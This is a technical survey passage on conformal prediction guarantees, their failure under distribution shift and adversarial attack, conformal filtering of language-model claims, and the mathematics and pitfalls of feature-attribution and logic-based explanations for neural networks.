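Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a sharper version by slightly changing the distribution of the data. For any input x and any answer y, however implausible, they let an example be exactly (x, y) with a tiny probability ε. Otherwise it comes from the original distribution, which practically never produces exactly x. Under the changed distribution, y is the only right answer at x, so the method's set at x must contain y with a probability of at least 90%. But the added point appears among n examples with a probability of at most nε, so the method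 usually receives the same data as before. Its set at x must therefore contain y with a probability of at least 90% − nε under the original distribution. Since ε can be as small as we like and y could be any answer, the set must contain each possible answer with a probability of at least 90%.

A program that ignores the data can do just as well by returning every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The theorem applies even when the true distribution is simple, because the method has to allow for a change in the distribution that it cannot detect. Assuming that the right answer varies smoothly with the input would rule out such a change, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

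Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, coverage within every group that makes up at least a given share of the population. The ordinary method achieves this when run at a stricter level. If it misses at most 0.5% of all patients, it misses at most 5% of any group that contains a tenth of them, even if all the misses fall in that group. But ranges with 99.5% coverage are generally much wider than ranges with 95% coverage, and Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better.

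Guarantees become practical for groups chosen in advance. If the groups do not overlap, as with age bands, each group gets a separate threshold, computed from its calibration examples. At an error level of 10%, a group with fewer than nine calibration examples gets sets that contain every possible answer. The groups can also be the classes themselves, so that the sets miss a rare disease no more often than the chosen error level allows.

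For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold of any group that contains the input. This works well only if the collection of groups has a small VC dimension, a measure of its complexity, compared with the amount of data. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 numbers and the groups are all the balls in that space that contain a given share of the population. With 1,535 examples or fewer, no method that works for all exchangeable data can improve on the stricter overall level.

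### When the data change

Suppose 90% of the calibration images show daytime scenes, and the prediction sets cover 95% of these but only 45% of the night-time scenes. Overall coverage is then 90%. If half the images in deployment show night-time scenes, coverage falls to 70%.

If we know how the mix has changed, we can correct for it by weighting the calibration images. Each image's weight is the share of images of its type in deployment divided by their share in the calibration set. Night-time images get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and daytime ones 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The threshold is now the smallest score for which the calibration images at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the new image's weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores 90% coverage if the relation between images and labels has not changed. Weighting also works if the classes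 become more or less common but the images within each class stay the same. Separate thresholds for day and night would preserve coverage under any mix of the two, but they require enough night-time calibration images.

In practice the change is often unknown. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage without assuming anything about the data. For weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, the loss is at most

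Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes if example i and the new example swap places. The measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new one. With 99 equally weighted examples, each at a distance of 0.02 from the new one, the loss is at most 4 percentage points.

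If the data drift over time, giving older examples less weight reduces the bound. On records of electricity use in Australia, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while a weighted version stayed close to it. These fixed weights also keep the full guarantee if the data have not changed. But the bound is useful only if the distances are small, and nobody can compute them without knowing how the data have changed.

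Sudden changes can be too large for any such correction. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that in the tasks where coverage collapsed, scores rose so much that the shares of old and new scores below some threshold differed by 68 to 96 percentage points. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recalibrate on new, unlabeled images by using the classifier's own guesses as labels. This reduced the loss of coverage on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but made the sets larger.

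### Sets that withstand an attack

An attack breaks exchangeability because it perturbs the new image but not the calibration images. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked the prediction sets of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and reduced their coverage to nearly zero with very small perturbations.

Robust conformal methods allow for the largest change in score that an attack can cause. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, bound this change by using a network with a known Lipschitz constant. If a perturbation of length ε can change any score by at most Lε, they return every label whose score is at most q + Lε. The right label's score on the clean image is at most q in 90% of cases, and the attack can raise it by at most Lε, so coverage is still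 at least 90%. With L = 2.5 and ε = 0.02, a threshold of 0.85 rises to 0.90, so the set now includes labels with a confidence of only 10%.

On ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target and an ℓ2 radius of 0.02, the sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average. Sets of that size rule out most classes but are too large to identify what an image shows. Test coverage was 97.4%, well above the target because the sets are enlarged to allow for an attack. A competing method based on randomized smoothing, CAS, returned all 1,000 labels for every image. The radius of 0.02 is about a seventh of 36/255, the smallest radius in the LipNeXt results.

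Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced the computation needed for the smoothing approach by counting how many noisy copies of an image pass a score threshold. They choose the threshold so that, in 90% of cases, the right label passes on at least 60% of the copies. By the half-space argument behind randomized smoothing, an attack of length 0.25 can reduce this share from 60% to about 40% if the noise has σ = 0.5. The robust set therefore contains every label that passes on at least 40% of the copies.

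The shares are estimated from a limited number of copies, so each class's share needs a safety margin, which is probably why CAS returned every ImageNet label. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski obtained small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies per image, whereas earlier methods needed thousands. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes a method that uses a single noisy copy.

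Another option is to keep the ordinary small sets and compute how far their coverage could fall under attack. Massena and colleagues found a mistake similar to overfitting in two earlier bounds of this kind. Their own method avoids this mistake by using a separate set of evaluation images, and its bounds hold for all attack sizes at once.

The quick robustness test of Zargarbashi and colleagues uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that bounds the average of a chosen loss instead of the share of missed answers. With an unlucky calibration set, the true rate of inputs that pass the test but are successfully attacked can exceed the 5% limit.

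### Filtering the claims of a language model

For a multiple-choice question, the options take the place of the labels, and the set contains the right option with 90% probability. Open-ended answers need a different approach, because nobody can list all possible texts. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes a method that Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. The method splits an answer into claims, scores each claim's risk of being false, and deletes the claims whose risk is too high.

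Suppose we know which claims are false in each of 99 calibration answers. For each answer, we record the lowest risk score of any false claim, or infinity if every claim is true. We take the 10th smallest of these numbers as the threshold and keep only the claims in a new answer that have a lower risk score. By the same ranking argument as before, the probability that all the remaining claims are true is at least 90%.

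This guarantee limits false claims but not omissions. If the risk scores are poor, the filter may have to delete nearly everything, and an answer with no claims left counts as a success. The guarantee also depends on how claims are checked. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using a language-inference model to judge whether a reference text supports each claim. The 90% then refers to that model's verdicts, so the guarantee does not cover its errors.

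A single threshold can also fail on difficult questions while being too strict on easy ones. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, let the threshold depend on features of the prompt. On reasoning problems, factual questions and image descriptions, they report coverage near the target at each level of difficulty, with smaller sets than the standard method. The impossibility theorems still apply, so such a guarantee must be limited to chosen features or rely on further assumptions. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies conformal thresholds while a model is still reasoning, and also reports coverage close to each target tested.

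Users rarely ask the same mix of questions as a calibration set contains. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-7B, an older language model, was calibrated on grade-school mathematics problems with a target coverage of 88%. On increasingly different questions, up to graduate-level science, coverage stayed above a theoretical minimum, which is roughly the target minus the total variation distance between the old and new data. This is weak evidence of robustness, because grade-school problems are so easy to tell from graduate-level science that the distance between the questions is close to 1, and subtracting it from 88% leaves no guarantee. A bound based only on the scores could be tighter, but estimating how the right answers' scores have changed requires labelled examples of the new questions.

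## Scoring the importance of input features, and how the scores mislead

A prediction set lists the answers that remain plausible for an input but does not explain them. The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, which scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel or an applicant's income, contributed to the output. Coverage and certified radius have exact definitions, but "contribution" can be defined in several ways, which can give different scores for the same network and input.

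### Slopes and paths

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. For the small network with two inputs, we use the lead of class 2 over class 1 as the output. At (0, 1) the lead is 5, and its slopes are −20 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. A tiny change in x₁ therefore moves the lead four times as much as the same change in x₂.

Gradients can miss the effect of larger changes. The function 1 − relu(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is zero, although the output would drop to 0 if x did. Integrated gradients, a method meant to fix this, average the slopes along the straight line from a baseline input x̄, which represents the absence of the features, to the actual input x. The score of feature j is

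(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × (average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line)

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores of all features always add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness.

The choice of baseline can determine which features appear important. In the small network, the baseline (0, 0) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 5. The baseline (0.2, 1), where class 1 leads by 0.4, gives x₁ a score of 5.4 and x₂ a score of 0. With an all-black baseline, every black pixel in an image scores zero, regardless of how the network uses it.

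### Sharing out a prediction

Lloyd Shapley proposed another way of assigning credit in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i, out of d features, is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the average amount that the feature adds if the features join one at a time in random order.

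Suppose a model has two features. Its output is 0 with neither, 0.6 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second, and 1 with both. The first feature adds 0.6 if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second, so its score is the average, 0.7. The second adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its score is 0.3. Together the features produce 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and each gets half of this extra.

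Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency.* The scores add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.
- *Symmetry.* Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- *Dummy.* A feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
- *Additivity.* If v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its two scores.

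The axioms make the scores unique once v is fixed, but they don't determine v.

### What replaces a missing feature

A network needs a value for every input, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs x₁. The table gives the scores for the input (1, 1) under three kinds of replacement.

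| Replacement for missing features | v, neither | v, x₁ only | v, x₂ only | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Values from random examples (interventional) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Values from examples that match the known features (conditional) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model ignores x₂, but the conditional version still credits it because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that a feature the model ignores always scores zero in the interventional version but can have a nonzero score in the conditional one. The drawback of the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0).

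Experts disagree about whether to use the interventional or the conditional version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because impossible inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) points out that the original paper on SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, used the conditional version, but the most common software computes the interventional one.

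The choice between interventional and conditional scores can decide the outcome of an audit. If x₁ is an applicant's postcode and x₂ is their ethnicity, the interventional scores correctly indicate that the model does not use ethnicity, while the conditional scores correctly indicate that its decisions are associated with ethnicity.

### The cost of exact scores

Shapley's formula covers all 2ᵈ subsets of the d input features. That is about a million subsets for 20 features and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Computing the values exactly is NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so practical tools approximate them.

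*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes how the popular method KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. KernelSHAP evaluates a random sample of feature sets and fits a sum of feature scores to the results by weighted least squares. Sets with very few or nearly all features get the most weight. With ten features, a set of one counts 70 times as much as a set of five. Fitting every set would give the exact Shapley values, but sampling introduces random variation and bias.

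The replacement values also come from a sample meant to represent the whole data distribution, so repeated runs with different samples can give different explanations for the same model and input, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes. Larger samples reduce this variation but don't determine which kind of replacement to use.

### Maps that ignore the network

For images, researchers usually display attributions as heatmaps called saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the originals. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of the training images, then compared its maps with those of a normally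 trained network.

Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, and so did the maps of GradCAM, which uses gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but it sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network, so they would be useless for finding a fault in the weights.

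Integrated gradients maps still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the correlation between their absolute values stayed high. The method multiplies slopes by the difference between input and baseline, so the outline of the picture remains visible even if the slopes are meaningless.

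*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised.

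Researchers still use the checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies them to a new type of vision transformer. Given the objections, failing a check on one task is a reason to doubt the method only on that task. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, because a map of pure noise computed from the weights would change whenever the weights did.

### Same predictions, different scores

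Adebayo et al. cite early work in which Ghorbani et al. and Kindermans et al. deliberately manipulated saliency maps. The small network shows why this is possible. When x₂ = 1 and x₁ increases from 0.117 to 0.118, class 2's lead falls only from 2.66 to 2.63, but a unit switches on and the slope of that lead with respect to x₁ changes from −20 to −37. A deep network has a huge number of these units, so an attacker can search for a tiny perturbation that changes the gradient map but keeps the prediction.

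Someone who controls the model can also change the scores without changing the input. In the example with two identical features, replacing the model x₁ with the model x₂ changes no prediction on any input that occurs, but it changes the interventional scores from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0.5. A company could use this to shift the score from ethnicity to postcode without changing any decision.

This can also happen by accident, because training may produce either of two equally accurate models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete (ranking every pair of features). In the example, a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it isn't stable. Averaging the scores over many trained models restores stability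 but leaves the correlated features tied.

### When scores are no better than guessing

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In a study of clinical trials, for example, Liu and colleagues concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the treatment's estimated benefit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be unfounded for any method that is complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

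With a single feature, completeness fixes the score, which must equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline inputs. Let these be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = x + c · (relu(x − 0.2) + relu(−x − 0.2))

This function equals x between −0.2 and 0.2, whatever c is. But its score at x = 0 is −0.32c, so the score is 1 for c = −3.125 and −1 for c = 3.125. We can give a function any score by changing it only outside the interval. A falling function can therefore get the same score as a rising one. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

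The theorem applies to any input, any feature and any two kinds of behaviour within a distance δ of the input, such as rising and falling. It assumes that some baseline inputs lie outside this range, and that the class of models can combine either behaviour with simple bends elsewhere, as moderately large ReLU networks can. Suppose a rule based only on the feature's score outputs "rising" with a probability of at least 80% for every rising model. Then it also does so for some falling model, so its worst-case accuracy is no better than that of a biased coin tossed without looking at the model.

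This is a worst-case result about which models exist, so it doesn't show that the scores of any particular trained network are misleading. But the models can be simple. One example is ax² − x, with a drawn from the standard normal distribution. If the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for 30% of draws. Bilodeau and colleagues put this figure between 25% and 50% for a family of such models, though it can fall outside that range unless the baseline's mean is also restricted.

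They also tested the scores on small networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

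Some questions escape the theorem:

- *Tiny changes.* The gradient correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature.
- *Linear models.* The slope is the same everywhere, so all the usual methods recover the model's behaviour.
- *Direct tests.* Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and look at the output. With a known Lipschitz constant, enough runs give a guarantee. For ten features and a constant of 1, about 20,000 runs detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

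The theorem is also consistent with completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between this output and the baseline average. But it is a mistake to use a feature's share of that difference to predict how the output would change if the feature changed.

### Credit for irrelevant features

Shapley values can also mislead people who want to know which features were enough to produce a decision. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. One of their examples is a decision tree with four binary features. It outputs 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise.

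The output is 0 whenever x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 0, whatever x₁ is, so x₁ is irrelevant to the output when all four features are 0. But for that input, with all 16 inputs equally likely, x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.17, which is larger in absolute value than the −0.12 that each of the other three features gets.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in 10% of individual predictions, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones however many features there are.

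Their conclusion that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations goes too far, because the model does use x₁. Learning that x₁ = 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the Shapley value correctly reflects this. The score is misleading only if someone reads it as a reason for the decision.

Both researchers later narrowed their criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problem to the value function rather than Shapley's formula. In its example, a model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), only x₁ matters, but x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 0.25. Fixing x₁ = 1 raises the average output by 0.25 when x₂ is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 when x₂ = 1, so the two effects cancel in x₁'s score.

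Their remedy is to set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The scores in this example become 1 and 0, and those in the decision tree become 0, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. Irrelevant features now always score zero, and Shapley's axioms still hold. But computing the new scores is NP-hard for some simple kinds of circuit whose usual scores are easy to compute. The new value function also ignores features that make a prediction more likely without guaranteeing it. In a July talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) still called rigorous explanation with SHAP a myth, and again proposed corrected scores.

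### Whether attributions help people

A mathematically sound score is of little practical use if it doesn't help people make better decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Heatmaps that highlighted important words improved their decisions, but so did heatmaps that highlighted random words. At least part of the benefit therefore probably came from something other than the importance scores.

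Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI from highlighted sections of a graph. The highlighting overlapped the section that determined the decision by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did well, and some whose predictions were accurate described the wrong rule when asked how the AI decided. Because the AI was simulated, these difficulties can't be due to errors in an attribution method.

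In the test closest to real use, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews with either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley score. Explanations consistently made the participants more confident, but none of the eight kinds improved accuracy. That combination is dangerous when the reviewer is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Common measures of an explanation's quality, such as how few features it highlights, did not predict how clear or useful people found it.

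The scores also depend on how the data are prepared, which is a problem for auditors. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into different bands can change the scores and make a model appear to depend less on age than it does. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on tabular data and found that none was best in every case. It warns against choosing a method by reputation when people will use the scores to contest decisions or check fairness. It recommends that software let users choose the method and see how accurate each one has been in tests.

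## Explanations defined by lost information or logical proof

An attribution gives each feature a number, but it is often unclear what the number predicts. Another kind of explanation is a claim that the output will stay the same, or nearly the same, as long as a given set of features keep their values, however the other features change. Anyone who can run the network can test this claim. Kutyniok argues that legal requirements favour explanation methods with a theoretical basis, and names information theory as a recent source of one, alongside Shapley values.

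### Keeping some features and randomising the rest

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, made this claim precise for a classifier Φ that outputs one score between 0 and 1. Let x be the input and S the set of features to keep. The random input y agrees with x on S and takes random values elsewhere. The distortion of S is

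D(S) = E[½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²]

and the explanation is the smallest set whose distortion stays within a chosen limit. The name comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress data if some error is acceptable. Here the kept features are the compressed description, and the error is the change in the network's output.

Suppose Φ outputs 1 if "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" is true and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 0) the output is 1. The table shows what happens if each randomised feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

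| Features kept | Probability that the output stays 1 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| x₁ | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₃ | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The explanation is x₁ alone with a distortion limit of 1/8, and x₁ and x₂ together with any lower limit. Keeping x₃ as well as x₁ increases the distortion, because x₃ = 0 is evidence against the output. A larger set can therefore be a worse explanation, which makes it hard to search for good sets one feature at a time.

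### Why nobody can promise the smallest set

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) call a set of features δ-relevant if fixing their values preserves the classifier's output with probability at least δ. They proved that, for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. Computer scientists assume that this class is much harder than NP. An input with d features has 2ᵈ feature subsets, and computing the exact probability for even one subset means counting over all possible values of the other features.

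Sampling can estimate the probability without the counting, and 10,000 random fillings give a standard error of at most half a percentage point. But a second theorem shows that finding a small set stays hard even if borderline probabilities don't matter. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set at most d^(1−α) times as large as the smallest one, for any α > 0. Keeping all d features already gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one, so in the worst case no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than this trivial answer.

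The proof encodes a logic problem in the classifier. For a formula with ten variables, it replaces each variable with the AND of seven new inputs. The classifier outputs 1 if the resulting formula is true or if 10,001 further inputs are all 1. We then ask for a 0.9-relevant set at the all-ones input.

If some assignment makes the formula true, we keep the seven inputs of every variable that should be true and randomise everything else. Each variable that should be false then has a 1/128 chance of being true, so the formula holds with a probability of at least 92%, and 70 features or fewer are enough. If no assignment works, the output can be 1 only through the 10,001 further inputs, so the explanation must keep them all. An algorithm whose sets were never more than 100 times too large would return at most 7,000 features in the solvable case and at least 10,001 in the unsolvable one. We could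 therefore use the size of its set to decide whether the formula can be made true, and no known method does this quickly for large formulas of this kind.

ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent such classifiers, so the theorems apply to them. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that practical guarantees for interpreting networks are infeasible without further restrictions. This conclusion holds for guarantees that a set is close to the smallest possible, but the theorems concern the worst-case network and input. Sampling can still confirm that a proposed set preserves the output with about the stated probability, which is the more useful guarantee.

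Practical methods give up the guarantee on size. Macdonald and colleagues replace the choice between keeping and randomising with a number sᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature, mix the original value and the random one in that proportion, and use gradient descent to minimise

D(s) + λ(s₁ + … + s_d)

A larger λ gives a shorter explanation. The method estimates the distortion without sampling by passing a normal distribution through the network and replacing the result at each layer with the nearest normal distribution. The optimization problem can have many local minima, so the method may miss the best mask.

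They tested it by starting from a random image, restoring the original pixels in order of importance, and measuring how quickly the score returned to its original value. On MNIST digits, the score recovered faster with the new method than with any of seven others, including SHAP. On colour photographs, the new method did best only while few pixels had been restored. The test used 50 images from each collection, and it favours the new method because it measures almost exactly what that method minimises.

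### What to put in the gaps

As with Shapley scores, the values that replace missing features determine what the explanation means. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data and the replacement values maintain this equality, keeping x₂ alone preserves the output with certainty instead of with probability 1/2.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, warn that replacing parts of an image with noise or blur produces images unlike any in the training data, on which the network's behaviour may be arbitrary. They suggest filling those parts with an image generator instead. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which this hides a fault. A classifier meant to recognise boats recognises water instead. If we keep only the boat, a realistic generator adds water around it, so the output stays the same and the boat appears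 to be the reason. Filling that ignores the connection between boats and water shows that the output depends on the water. Unrealistic filling can therefore be better for finding such shortcuts, despite the risk that Kolek and colleagues describe.

Kolek and colleagues also apply masks to other representations of an input. They represent images by wavelets, because single pixels mean little to people. They represent sounds by frequencies, which makes it possible to ask, for example, whether a classifier of musical instruments depends more on a signal's magnitude or its phase.

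### Sets that prove the answer

If δ is 1, the kept features determine the output, whatever values the others take. Logicians call such a set an abductive explanation if no feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee. In the example, the abductive explanation consists of x₁ and x₂. How the other features are filled in now matters only in which values it allows.

Finding the smallest such set is still extremely hard, but finding one from which no feature can be dropped takes only one verifier check per feature. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes the procedure. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each is freed, a verifier checks whether the output can now change. If it can, the feature is fixed again. If it can't, the feature stays free. At (1, 1, 0), freeing x₁ or x₂ can change the output,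 so both stay fixed. Freeing x₃ can't change it, so x₃ is dropped from the set.

One pass is enough because fixing more features never invalidates a proof, although it can lower a probability, as fixing x₃ did. The result depends on the order in which features are freed. For "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" at (1, 1, 1), freeing x₁ first gives the explanation "x₂ and x₃", although x₁ alone would be enough.

Huang and Marques-Silva report that earlier work by Ignatiev and colleagues could explain networks with only a few tens of ReLU units. They made the task easier by letting the free features move only within a distance ε of the input. Each question then becomes an ordinary robustness query, which existing verifiers can answer. In the small two-input network at (0, 1), with each input allowed to change by up to 0.2, raising x₁ to 0.2 changes the class. If x₁ stays at 0, the scores are 3x₂ and 8x₂, so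 class 2 wins for every allowed x₂. The explanation is therefore x₁.

With ε = 0.15, which is below the certified radius of 0.159, nothing needs to be fixed, so the explanation is empty. This is correct, but a user can't learn from it why the network chose class 2. Without a distance limit, the explanation can instead be too large. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that altering a small patch of an image can often change the prediction, so a set that proves the answer has to cover much of the image, however small the object is.

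The size of network this method can explain now depends largely on the verifier. In the 2026 verification competition, tools settled most of the single queries on networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, but an explanation needs 784 queries for an MNIST digit and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. At two minutes per query, roughly the competition's limit for the aircraft networks, the digit would take up to 26 hours and the photograph up to seven months. Later queries also tend to be harder, because more features are free. If the verifier runs out of time on a query, we can keep that feature fixed. The proof remains valid, but the set may contain unnecessary features.

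### Two provers and a classifier

One can train a classifier that sees only features chosen by a selector, instead of explaining an existing network. High accuracy doesn't prove that these features are informative. Suppose the task is to tell boats from islands, and both kinds of picture contain sea and sky. The selector could always pass on a patch of sea for boats and a patch of sky for islands. The classifier would then be right every time, although neither patch's content indicates the class.

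Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, prevent this by adding an adversary. Merlin selects features that help the classifier, Arthur, find the right class, while Morgana selects features from the same image to mislead it. Arthur gets no information about who selected the features and may answer "don't know". If Arthur answered "island" whenever it was shown sky, Morgana could mislead it by selecting the sky in a picture of a boat.

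Two measured error rates describe the result, each for the worse of two classes. Let ε_c be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails with Merlin's features, and ε_s the share on which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. The guarantee concerns precision, the probability that another input containing the same selected feature has the same class. The average precision of Merlin's features is at least

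1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s/B), where k = κ/α

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The other two numbers, κ and α, are assumptions. With equal classes, ε_c = 5%, ε_s = 1% and k = 1, the precision is at least 94%, so on average a selected feature carries at least 0.67 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class. With k = 50, the bounds drop to 61% and 0.03 bits.

The asymmetric feature correlation κ measures how much more concentrated a group of features can be in a few inputs of one class than in those of the other. Suppose one class has six pictures with a different fruit in each and one picture with six fish, while the other has six pictures with one of those fish in each and one picture with all six fruits. If Arthur takes any fruit as a sign of the first class and any fish as a sign of the second, he fails on only one picture in seven. But each fruit appears once in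 each class, so its precision is 50%. In this example κ is 6. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, κ can grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

The number α compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does, on inputs where a suitable feature exists. An auditor whose Morgana searches less well than the company's Merlin will measure a low ε_s and trust features that carry little information. For two pairs of MNIST digits, Wäldchen and colleagues estimated the precision directly from other images that shared a selected feature. This estimate was always above the bound computed with constant κ and α, which is some evidence that these assumptions hold on very simple data.

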